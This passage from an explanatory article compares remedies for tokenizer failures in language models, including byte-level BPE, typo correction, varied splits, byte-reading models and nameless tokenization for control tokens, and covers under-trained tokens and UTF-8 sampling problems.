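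When it used reasoning, the final model finished its answers on the main benchmarks at least as often as the original, but it still ran on in about half of the cases on two tasks involving letters. Sampling is also risky because the model chooses the three bytes of a Chinese character separately, and one unlucky choice can produce a different character or invalid text. Zhang and colleagues added a filter, but it blocks only the invalid text.

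### Which remedy removes which failure?

| Remedy | Text with no token | Fragmentation | Typed control tokens | Under-trained tokens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | removes | leaves | leaves | leaves, and adds incomplete tokens | more tokens for unusual characters |
| Typo corrector | reduces | reduces for the typos it covers | leaves | leaves | changes some correct words |
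| Varied splits in training | leaves | reduces | leaves | should reduce for some | worse prediction of normal text if used in pre-training |
| Reading bytes | removes | removes the change of split, but not the unfamiliar spelling | leaves | removes most, but rare byte sequences remain | about a quarter of the speed |
| Nameless tokenization | leaves | leaves | removes | leaves | new prompt-building software |

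The entry for varied splits and under-trained tokens is a prediction, since Steger and colleagues did not test it. In the toy corpus, the tokens "lo" and "es" never occur after the four merges, but random splitting would make them occur again, and the model would learn something about them. Random splitting would not help with a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it produces only shorter tokens and can't add a long string that the training text lacks.

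A byte vocabulary has almost no room for under-trained tokens. The exceptions include the 13 of 256 byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses and the converted Qwen model's 93 placeholders, but ordinary text produces neither. The model is still poor at Greek and Thai because it has had too little training on some sequences of bytes, even though it was trained on the individual bytes.

Developers can combine several of these remedies. Fine-tuning on varied splits works with byte-level BPE and doesn't slow the model down, and developers can add nameless tokenization without retraining. A byte model has no alternative splits to train on, but its control tokens still need protection, because the converted model kept the chat template and the reserved entries it uses.
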